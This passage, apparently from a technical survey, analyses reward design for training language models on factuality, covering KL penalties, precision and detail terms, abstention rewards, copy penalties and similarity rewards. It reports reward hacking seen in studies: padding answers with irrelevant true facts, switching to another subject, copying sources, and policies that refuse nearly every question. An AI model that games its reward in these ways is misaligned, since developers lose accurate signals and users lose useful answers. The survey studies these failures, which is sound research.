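Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and a KL penalty ought to counteract this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy under the penalty gives some probability to every response the reference model could write. But that probability may be tiny. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, a difference of only 0.1 in total score shifts the odds between two responses by a factor of 22,000. If the reward adds small terms for style or length to a term for correctness, two correct solutions will seldom have the same total, and a weak penalty does little to keep the policy producing the lower-scoring one.

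*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes some of the loss of diversity to the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it only lightly penalizes abandoning a kind of response that the reference model often wrote. The forward divergence penalizes this heavily. In the paper's experiments, training with the usual direction produced a single style of solution, while the forward direction produced several. The paper overstates the theory when it says that the usual direction forces a policy towards one solution. At the optimum, equally good solutions keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, though training may stop well short of that point.

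According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity falls continuously without a penalty, and a penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy on the training tasks. Staying close to the reference model helps the policy with new problems if that model is already capable, but hinders learning if it is weak.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found both outcomes with a model of half a billion parameters. It compared the penalty with replay, which trains the policy again on correct solutions it found earlier. On a task called PantryPlan, where the starting model already had a diversity score of 0.91, a $\beta$ of 0.3 gave a score of 0.931, against 0.557 for replay. The policy trained with the penalty also solved slightly more problems within eight attempts, 82.5 per cent against 79.7. On a task called MathIR,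 the same $\beta$ again gave more diversity than replay, 0.099 against 0.039, but the policy solved only 20.7 per cent of the problems within eight attempts, against 81.6 per cent for replay.

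## Long factual answers: precision, detail and relevance

A KL penalty limits how far a policy drifts, but the other reward terms still have to describe a good answer. For a biography or a long explanation, developers often start with factual precision, the share of claims in a response that evidence supports. A model rewarded only for precision can make fewer errors by writing less, as Pang and colleagues' two-token summaries illustrate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) added terms for detail and relevance and tested how the three work together.

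Researchers mainly at Meta wanted to improve reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models do well at mathematics but often do worse on facts. Across six benchmarks of long factual answers, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7 per cent precision, compared with 55.0 per cent for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

### How a checker counts claims

Chen and colleagues measured precision with a checker called VeriScore. A language model first splits the response into claims, each of which states one fact and makes sense on its own. The sentence "Founded in 1736 as an almshouse, Bellevue is a hospital in Manhattan" would give separate claims about the date, the almshouse and the location. VeriScore leaves out opinions and anything else that evidence could not settle. It then searches the web for each remaining claim and uses a language model to check whether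 the results support it. If the search results support $F$ of the $T$ claims, the precision is $F/T$.

The original program takes about two minutes per response, which is too slow for training. By processing all the sentences and claims in parallel, Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds, though the checker still needed 32 H100 processors of its own. (Measuring how similar a response is to a piece of evidence would be much cheaper, but a false sentence can closely resemble a true one.)

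VeriScore's mistakes are mostly rejections of true claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. It treats a true claim as false if it finds no evidence for it, so the score depends heavily on which evidence it searches. When the team checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points. Training on such a score therefore tends to reward well-documented facts more than obscure ones, even when both are true.

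### Three terms and the exploits they target

The Meta reward for a response is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

where $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to another answer and 0 if it does not. A response that lacks the required layout, with separate reasoning and answer sections, gets −1 instead.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a response makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, because a response with one correct fact can have the same perfect precision as a response with fifty, and is far easier to write. The logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before.

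A reward that combines precision and detail can still be exploited. A model that recited the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score well on both. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version in an early experiment, when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

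The third term, which depends on a judge's verdict, is meant to prevent this. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which training started. It writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether the policy's answer is better. It is instructed not to check the facts or let length influence the verdict.

Four invented answers show how the terms add up. The first two are short and correct. The third is relevant and makes 50 claims, ten of them wrong, while the fourth gives 50 true facts about a different topic. Suppose the judge prefers only the third to its own answer. The last five columns give the total reward for five settings of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, with $\lambda$ listed first.

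| Answer | $F$ | $T$ | $J$ | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Five facts | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Relevant, with errors | 40 | 50 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| Off-topic, all true | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |

The one-fact answer does badly even without the detail term, because the extra 1 in the denominator halves its score. Amatya and colleagues point out that the first term therefore mildly rewards detail too. This effect fades quickly as the number of facts grows. An answer with five safe facts beats the long answer on precision, and a $\lambda$ of 0.01 is too small to change that.

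The off-topic answer gets the highest reward under every setting. With $\lambda$ at 0 and $\mu$ at 0.1, the judge's approval adds about as much reward as ten percentage points of precision, so the relevant answer could have at most five errors in its 50 claims without falling behind. $\mu$ would have to be about 0.2 for the answer with ten errors to come out ahead.

A policy may not find this exploit, because it learns only from the responses it writes. Chen and colleagues used a variant of GRPO with four responses per question, which subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If none of the four responses goes off topic, training on that group does not reward going off topic.

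### What each combination of terms did

Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model once for each of the five settings. They first fine-tuned it on examples of careful reasoning about facts, then ran reinforcement learning on about 4,000 questions. The results below are averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

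| Terms | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
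| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With precision as the only reward term, the policy wrote more supported claims than the original model and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped prevent short answers. But the win rate fell to 43.5 per cent, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the facts being less relevant to the question.

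Adding the detail term at a weight of 0.01 raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate dropped to 36.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant. General statements are easier to get right, which would explain why precision rose along with detail. The size of the change is still surprising, because going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward through the detail term. The table includes no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the results vary by chance.

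Precision with relevance gave the best win rate, 54.4 per cent, and Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so their final reward has no separate detail term. The model wrote almost as many supported claims as the one trained on precision alone, so the judge's relevance term seems to have changed which facts the policy included more than how many. Using all three terms with $\lambda$ at 0.01 added about four more supported claims but lowered precision by one point and the win rate by 2.6 points.

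At a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the policy wrote 88 per cent more supported claims than the original model, but the win rate fell to 45.7 per cent. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 28 of them supported, and the policy adds ten true but irrelevant facts. If the judge's verdict stays the same, the reward rises by 0.062 when $\lambda$ is 0 and by 0.092 when it is 0.1. The judge's approval is worth 0.1, so padding raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of approval by more than 62 percentage points at the lower setting, or 92 points at the higher one. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to pad even when $\lambda$ was 0, but one pass through the training questions may have been too short for it to learn to do so.

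The win rate is a poor guide to factual accuracy. GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, to those of its non-reasoning counterpart 68 per cent of the time, although QwQ-32B's precision was 13 points lower. A reward based only on the judge's preferences would therefore be a poor way to reduce errors. Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues did not have people check any answers, so all their results depend on automatic scores. However, they used a different version of the checker and a stronger judge for evaluation than for training, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned the quirks of one scorer.

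### Irrelevant facts in the reproduction study

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the Meta method and four others. Their run had 400 training steps, about 11 per cent of the original number, and updated only a small set of added parameters. Precision rose from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent on biographies and from 61.9 to 64.7 per cent on a set of general questions, but the number of supported claims fell on both. The published gains were about 20 points, and the number of supported claims rose. Amatya and colleagues trained too little to show that the full method fails, and they do not claim to have shown it.

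Their evidence about the reward itself is stronger. They used a language model to judge whether each claim was relevant to the question, and called supported but irrelevant claims "filler". The policy trained on the Meta reward included filler in 36 per cent of its biographies. Biographies with more filler claims received higher rewards on average.

In an answer about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the policy wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This scored 0.93 on the first term. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. The same policy's typical biography had about 25 claims, a third of them supported, which gives 0.33, or 0.43 with the judge's approval. An answer that only admits ignorance makes no claims, so it scores 0 on the first term and close to 0 overall. For an obscure person, changing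 the subject therefore scores more than twice as high as attempting the biography.

Those answers came from a first run that had left out the relevance term by mistake. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the term included and found no measurable benefit. The two policies' scores on long answers differed by less than two points, and the reward still rose with the amount of filler. The term adds 0.1 to the reward when the judge prefers the new policy's answer. This happened about a third of the time, so the term contributed 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. Its influence on training depends on how much it varies between responses. Its standard deviation was about 0.05, which a five-point spread in precision would match.

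However, this does not show that the reward taught the policy to write filler. Every method that produced long answers also produced filler, in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, and the Meta reward's 36 per cent is at the bottom of that range. The human labellers confirmed 99 per cent of the claims marked relevant but only 55 per cent of those marked irrelevant, so the relevance labels are also too strict. The study establishes that the formula rewards filler and that a weight of 0.1 does little to offset this. In Chen and colleagues' longer training, the same weight raised the win rate by 11 points, so the term may need more than 400 steps to take effect.

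### Rewards that favour short answers

A model has much more reason to be brief when a single unsupported claim loses it the whole point. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise, then subtracted 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text and up to 0.2 for a lack of detail. The detail penalty was the full 0.2 for an answer that was sufficient but had no extra information, and zero for a rich, comprehensive one.

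Suppose each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with 20 claims is entirely correct 12 per cent of the time, and one with five claims 59 per cent of the time. Cutting the answer from 20 claims to five gains 0.47 in reward on average and loses at most 0.2.

The policies did give shorter answers. Wang and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and tested it on questions about a supplied document. The share of answers with no errors rose from 35.0 to 82.3 per cent, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Accuracy per claim rose from 85.2 to 95.4 per cent. Multiplying the number of claims by their accuracy shows that correct claims per answer fell by about half, from about 12.1 to 5.9, while incorrect claims fell from about 2.1 to 0.3.

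On biographies, the share of error-free answers from a second model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 5.0 to 44.0 per cent, while its claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2. Part of that gain came from declining to answer, because the evaluation counted an answer with no claims as correct. The trained Qwen models declined to answer about 30 per cent of the biography questions.

### What to pay for "I don't know"

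Declining can be the best response to a question the model cannot answer, and several rewards pay for it explicitly. Let a correct answer earn $c$, a wrong one $w$ and an abstention $a$. If the policy's chance of being right is $p$, an attempt earns $pc + (1-p)w$ on average, so answering pays better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{a - w}{c - w}.$$

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several values of $a$ for short factual questions, with $c = 1$ and $w = -1$. The table also shows the short-answer rewards from Wang and colleagues and from KnowRL, another method in the reproduction study.

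| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, two values | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| TruthRL, negative | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| TruthRL, neutral | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| TruthRL, positive | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |

With only two reward values, a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same, so a GRPO group containing only these provides no training signal. The neutral setting rewards an abstention more than a wrong answer but less than a correct one. This makes abstaining more likely when the other responses in the group are wrong, and less likely when they are correct.

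Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents and tested it on four sets of questions. With the two-value reward, the model answered an average of 52.2 per cent of questions correctly and 47.7 per cent wrongly, and almost never abstained. With the neutral reward, correct answers fell by about eight points to 44.4 per cent, and wrong answers fell by about 29 points to 18.8 per cent.

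Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining and tested the policies on CRAG, whose training questions they had used. At −0.5, the policy answered 26.9 per cent of questions wrongly and abstained on 15.4 per cent. At 0, the neutral value, it answered 19.4 per cent wrongly and abstained on 24.0 per cent, and at +0.5 the figures were 15.8 and 33.7 per cent. The researchers judged the policies by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the neutral policy scored best, with 37.2 against 30.8 at −0.5 and 34.7 at +0.5. But this measure is the average of the reward that the neutral policy was trained on. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the policy trained at +0.5 scores higher than the neutral one, by 51.6 to 49.2. The right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, which training cannot determine.

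KnowRL rewards abstention so generously that a policy can learn to refuse almost every question. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than two-thirds sure, which is rare on hard questions. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the final policy refused 97 to 100 per cent of questions. A fifth run followed the published recipe, with initial fine-tuning and a low learning rate, and its policy refused only 0.2 per cent. That policy's average reward was about −0.64, although refusing everything would have earned +1 from this term. The recipe kept the policy from finding the exploit but did not remove it.

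The KnowRL model released by its developers refused 93.0 per cent of 500 questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, compared with 10.2 per cent before the training. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.00 to 5.71 per cent in the reproduction, because accuracy was calculated only over the questions it answered.

### A penalty that grows with the quality of the answer

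A developer can also change the weight on factuality from one response to the next. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for a medical model in *Baichuan-M3*. They started with the sum of two terms. The first is a task score from 0 to 1 that measures the medical quality of the response, and the second is a penalty for the share of its claims that are false or unproven. They describe two ways a model can game such a sum. It can dilute its errors with true statements of little value, or it can write short, overcautious answers.

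Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\, R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50(x - 0.85)}}$$

where $R_{\text{fact}}$ runs from −1 to 0. The penalty's weight is 0.007 at a task score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.993 at 0.95. Weak answers thus go almost unpunished for errors while the policy is still learning the medicine. (The section on mathematics rewards deals with such gates more generally.)

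The reward counters dilution by grouping claims with the same meaning and counting each group once. It also weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the response. This stops a policy from repeating one true fact in different words. It is less effective against a variety of true but irrelevant facts, because the weight compares each claim only with the response, not with the question.

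This training cut the share of refuted claims from 4.68 to 2.45 per cent and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64 to 2.07 per cent. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. Because the penalty rises steeply with the task score, a response can lose reward by getting better at the task. If a fifth of its weighted claims are unsupported, it earns 0.785 with a task score of 0.80 but only 0.715 with a task score of 0.90. At task scores around 0.85, this affects any response with more than 8 per cent of its weighted claims unsupported. The small drop on HealthBench suggests that the effect did little damage.

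### Copying the sources

When a model answers from documents that a search has retrieved, the usual reward is faithfulness, the share of its sentences that those documents support. Here the easiest way to be right is to copy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five or more words with the source. They found that the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. If the policy copies a share $\rho$ of its sentences, and the sources support a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of the others, the reward is

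$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Since $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$, copying more raises the reward even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained the model on this reward with GRPO and tried two common defences, a KL penalty and a term that subtracts points for copying. All figures except the answer length are percentages. "Empty" sentences are those the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column measures whether the answer contains the expected facts.

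| Training | Words per answer | Reward | Refusals | Text copied | Empty sentences | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 87.1 | 6.1 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 13.7 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 18.1 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 60.0 | 92.3 | 14.7 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 36.9 | 92.0 | 64.5 | 11.8 | 67.4 | 20.2 |

Without a defence, the answers shrank to about 14 words, most of them copied. The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues set the weight of the copying penalty to cancel the advantage of copied sentences exactly. It did so and reduced copying, but the policy turned to other sentences that the checker would not reject. The answers became worse than before because the policy now declined nearly two-thirds of the questions.

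Their alternative gives each sentence a credit and makes that credit a product:

$$r_s = [\text{not copied}] \times [\text{not empty}] \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

where each bracket is 1 or 0 and $p$ is the checker's estimate of the probability that the sources support the sentence. The last factor is 0 up to a probability of 0.5, about 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. A copied sentence earns nothing however well the sources support it, so no amount of support can make up for copying.

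They also changed how the advantage is calculated. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. In their samples, it reinforced 72.0 per cent of the copied sentences it acted on, compared with 75.5 per cent of the well-supported original ones. The new method compares each sentence's credit with the credit of all the sentences in the group, so a sentence without credit always ranks last.

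Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38 per cent, and the number of such sentences that were supported rose by a median of 46 per cent per answer. Copying, empty sentences and refusals were all less common than before training. Human annotators found 24.8 per cent of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, against 33.2 per cent before training. Two judge models rated the trained models' answers about as highly as the untrained models' answers, and higher than answers from the other training methods.

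The copy test only matches strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as original. The credit also gives the policy no incentive to decline a question. After training, the models refused less often even when the documents did not contain the answer. In those cases, a judge preferred the untrained models' refusals.

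## Three agents that deliberate: factuality, coherence and a divergence penalty

Measuring how closely an answer resembles the evidence is much cheaper than checking every claim in it. Shi, Qiu and Yu (2025), in *Group Deliberation Oriented Multi Agent Conversational Model for Complex Reasoning*, used such a measure to train a team of agents, each of which is a language model with an assigned role. Their reward is

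$$R = 0.6\, S_{\text{fact}} + 0.4\, S_{\text{cohe}} - 0.1\, D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}})$$

where $S_{\text{fact}}$ is the similarity between a proposed answer and some retrieved passages, $S_{\text{cohe}}$ is a judge model's score for the coherence of the final conclusion, and the last term penalises opinions that depart from a reference distribution. The team answers questions that need facts from several documents. Nothing in the reward checks whether the final answer is correct.

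### From question to conclusion

One agent generates viewpoints, three by default, each consisting of a candidate answer and its reasoning. To make them differ, Shi and colleagues multiply the question's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, by a different random vector of weights for each viewpoint.

A second agent, the verifier, retrieves five passages for each viewpoint and computes $S_{\text{fact}}$. It drops any viewpoint that scores below 0.75. The arbiter then combines the remaining viewpoints into one conclusion, which receives the coherence score.

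Shi and colleagues add a "self-game" rule to make the viewpoints more varied. It changes the random weights of viewpoint $k$ in the direction that increases

$$(s_k - \bar{s}_{-k})^2$$

where $s_k$ is the viewpoint's own $S_{\text{fact}}$ and $\bar{s}_{-k}$ is the average for the other viewpoints. Because the gap is squared, moving further below the others counts as much as moving further above them. Suppose the three viewpoints score 0.84, 0.82 and 0.77. The other two average 0.83, so the rule pushes the weakest one further down, and below 0.75 the verifier drops it. If all three have the same score, the rule does nothing, even if they all give the same answer. It spreads out the scores, which need not make the content more varied.

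The training algorithm is a version of PPO with an extra term for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are. Shi and colleagues intend this term to encourage exploration, but their printed objective subtracts the entropy, which would discourage it. This may be a misprint.

### What similarity to evidence measures

The verifier compares embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. If $v$ is the vector for the viewpoint and $e_1, \dots, e_5$ are those for the passages, the score is their average cosine similarity:

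$$S_{\text{fact}} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{v \cdot e_i}{\|v\|\,\|e_i\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The equations compare only vectors, and no model checks whether the passages support the viewpoint. Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe a larger score as stronger factual support.

The verifier uses cosine similarity to the viewpoint both to select the five passages and to score the viewpoint, so $S_{\text{fact}}$ is the highest average similarity that any five passages in the knowledge base could give. The calculation doesn't include the question, so a viewpoint about the wrong subject can score well if the knowledge base contains five passages that resemble it.

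The score also depends on how much the passages resemble each other. If the average cosine between pairs of passages is $c$, no viewpoint can score more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 4c}{5}}$$

because the best possible vector points in the average direction of the five. Five near-identical passages with $c = 0.9$ allow a score of 0.96. With $c = 0.4$ the limit is 0.72, so even a perfect answer would fail the 0.75 pass mark. This is awkward for questions that combine facts from different documents, since the relevant passages may have little in common. A simple statement that many similar passages repeat has an easier time.

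High similarity doesn't mean two sentences agree, either. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase had a cosine similarity to the headline of 0.82 to 0.95, and the negation 0.93 to 0.97. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase in eight models and tied with it in the ninth. A changed name can be just as hard to detect. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings but are different answers.

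Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested similarity as a way to detect answers that the source documents do not support. The detector combined cosine similarity with two other scores, and Sinha set its threshold to catch about 95 per cent of the unsupported answers. It flagged no supported answers when the unsupported ones were swapped in from other questions. When the unsupported answers were errors that ChatGPT had made, it flagged every supported answer, and cosine similarity alone did equally badly.

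GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge on the ChatGPT data, wrongly flagged only 7 per cent of the supported answers. It caught fewer of the unsupported ones, 67 per cent, but at that detection rate the similarity method still wrongly flagged about 78 per cent of the supported answers. Similarity is good for detecting off-topic answers but much worse for detecting plausible mistakes about the right subject.

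### Three invented viewpoints

The following example uses invented viewpoints and scores to illustrate the reward. Suppose five passages report, in almost identical words, that Marta Lind designed the Halden bridge and that it opened in 1931. Suppose also that each of the three viewpoints becomes the conclusion unchanged, the judge finds them equally coherent, and each has a divergence of 0.5 nats.

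| Invented viewpoint | True? | $S_{\text{fact}}$ | $S_{\text{cohe}}$ | KL | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "Lind drew up the plans for the Halden crossing, in use since 1931." | Yes | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.838 |
| Near-copy: "The Halden bridge, which Marta Lind designed, opened in 1931." | Yes | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.886 |
| Negated near-copy: "The Halden bridge, which Marta Lind did not design, opened in 1931." | No | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.880 |

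The near-copy scores highest, and the false viewpoint scores 0.042 higher than the correct paraphrase. All three are well above the 0.75 mark. The paraphrase would catch up with the false viewpoint only if the judge scored the latter's coherence at least 0.105 lower.

The false viewpoint could even get the highest reward. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that a long sentence about grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version containing two extra words, and 0.98 when one of the two sentences was negated. With those values, the near-copy would get a reward of 0.886 and the negated near-copy 0.898.

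Embedding models don't always rate a sentence as closer to its negation than to its paraphrase. In a larger test, Cao measured how often they could pick the true paraphrase over the negation. One model from the Sentence-Transformers family, which grew out of Sentence-BERT, was right 71 per cent of the time. On a harder test with three options, which combined negation with words of opposite meaning, it was right only 31 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Even a reward that is usually right can go wrong in training, as the Sudoku experiment showed.

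Cao also tried a fix that gives more weight to the parts of an embedding that distinguish a paraphrase from a negation. With 200 training examples, the fix raised the average accuracy of eight newer embedding models on the harder test from 59 to 74 per cent. It would make the false viewpoint less likely to win, but would not stop a policy from copying.

### Similarity as a reward in other work

A similarity reward can work well when people choose the reference text. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to explain answers to questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam. The reward compared each explanation with one a tutor wrote for the same question, so the model couldn't choose its own evidence. The model also got a separate point for the correct answer.

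Because nearly all explanations had high cosines, Pappone and colleagues subtracted from each one's cosine its similarity to an average of randomly chosen texts, then multiplied the difference by four. Judge models preferred these explanations to those from a model trained on a judge's scores. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 58.1 and 58.0 per cent, so the similarity term seems to have improved the explanations without making the answers more accurate. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could still game the term.

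In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expected one such exploit when they trained a model on Tibetan. Their embedding model covers several languages, so text that mixes languages can still get a high similarity score. They added a term that equals 1 if the text keeps to the right script and 0 if it doesn't. They call this a hard constraint, but they add it to the similarity term, with a weight of 1.0 for script and 1.5 for similarity. A mixed-language text therefore still gets a higher total than one in the right script if its similarity score, rescaled to 0–1, is more than 0.67 higher.

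Some failures have appeared in actual training. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) rewarded a model for text unlike its training data, and the model learned to produce blank space or repeat the same words. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), training on BERTScore, a similarity measure, hardly changed the score and slightly reduced how much source information the text preserved. Training on a judge's assessment of the content preserved more information, even though BERTScore fell.

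Testing whether one sentence follows from another is a more direct way to compare meanings. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, did this for a model that simplifies texts for language learners. A simplified passage scores 1 if it and the original sentence imply each other, 0.5 if only one implies the other, and 0 otherwise. If the checker is right, the negated near-copy in the bridge example would score 0 and the other two viewpoints would score 1. However, when its threshold was set to catch 94 per cent of ChatGPT's errors, the implication checker that Sinha tested also flagged every supported answer.

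### A judge's score for coherence

The coherence term won't reliably catch a false viewpoint, because a false statement can be perfectly coherent. The judge prompt in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tells the judge to score the connection between ideas and not to penalise factual errors. SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, similarly rates coherence (whether the sentences fit together) separately from consistency (whether anything contradicts the source).

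Judges are also only moderately good at scoring coherence. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two judge models with experts on SummEval. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on coherence was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.59 for Qwen 3.5. Simple classifiers using the judges' activations reached 0.68 for both, so some of the error arose when the judges turned what they had computed into a score.

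Shi and colleagues calculate their score as

$$S_{\text{cohe}} = \sigma\big(\text{LLM}_C(\text{prompt} + C) \cdot w + b\big)$$

where $C$ is the conclusion, $w$ and $b$ are parameters, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They do not explain how they chose $w$ and $b$, or whether $\text{LLM}_C$ supplies a number or its internal activations. If it supplies activations, and they fitted the parameters to expert ratings, the score might have the advantage that Haldar and colleagues found.

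$\text{LLM}_C$ also acts as the arbiter, so it appears to grade its own conclusions. If training updates the grader, the reward could rise because the grader starts giving higher scores to answers of the same quality. Grading with a frozen copy would prevent this, but the arbiter could still learn which phrases that copy scores highly.

Jeong and colleagues took several precautions against this kind of exploit. Their judge compared the simplified text with the original and was prompted to penalise repetitive template phrases heavily. They also subtracted a small amount for difficult words copied from the original, and used different judge models for the final evaluation. In English, the share of words at or below the target level rose from 72.6 to 81.6 per cent, while coherence fell from 86.9 to 82.9. That fall is easier to trust than a rise would have been, because the policy was not trained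 against the evaluation judges.

### When the penalty rewards agreement

Shi and colleagues say the KL term is meant for "avoiding excessive divergence of opinions", but they don't define the reference distribution. If it is the starting model's distribution, the term is an ordinary drift penalty, and a coefficient of 0.1 still allows a lot of drift, as the earlier bound showed. If it comes from the opinions of the whole group, the term rewards agreement.

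Suppose the reference is the average of three agents' distributions over two answers. Two agents give answer A a probability of 0.9, and the third gives answer B a probability of 0.9. The average is 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B. The divergence is 0.19 nats for each agent in the majority and 0.62 for the dissenter, so the dissenter's penalty is 0.044 larger. The dissenter's viewpoint needs an $S_{\text{fact}}$ about 0.07 higher to offset this, whether or not B is the correct answer. If all three agents had the same distribution, the penalty would be zero for all of them.

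Research on debates between language models shows why this could matter. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that when a correct answer was available in the group, agents that adopted another agent's answer improved more often than they got worse. But more agreement did not always lead to a better group decision. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes debates in which every agent came to support the same wrong answer.

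Telling the agents to care about being right may not prevent this. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested a prompt that offered agents a payoff for each correct answer. The prompt did not significantly reduce switches from correct to incorrect answers, and in many cases it increased them. These agents were not trained on Shi and colleagues' reward, so the results show a risk of valuing agreement but do not show an effect of the KL term in that reward.

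### One reward for the whole team

Shi and colleagues give no rule for dividing the reward between the agents. If all of them receive the same $R$, each gets credit for what the others did. Suppose the arbiter rewrites a conclusion and its coherence score rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The reward rises by 0.12, and training reinforces the viewpoint behind the conclusion as well as the better wording, even if that viewpoint is false.

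The same problem arises in simpler teams. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained a "thinker" that writes some reasoning and a "solver" that uses it to answer a mathematics problem. With a shared reward, the thinker gets full credit for a correct answer even if the solver would have found it alone. Li and colleagues instead gave agent $i$ credit for

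$$\Delta_i = R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{without } i}$$

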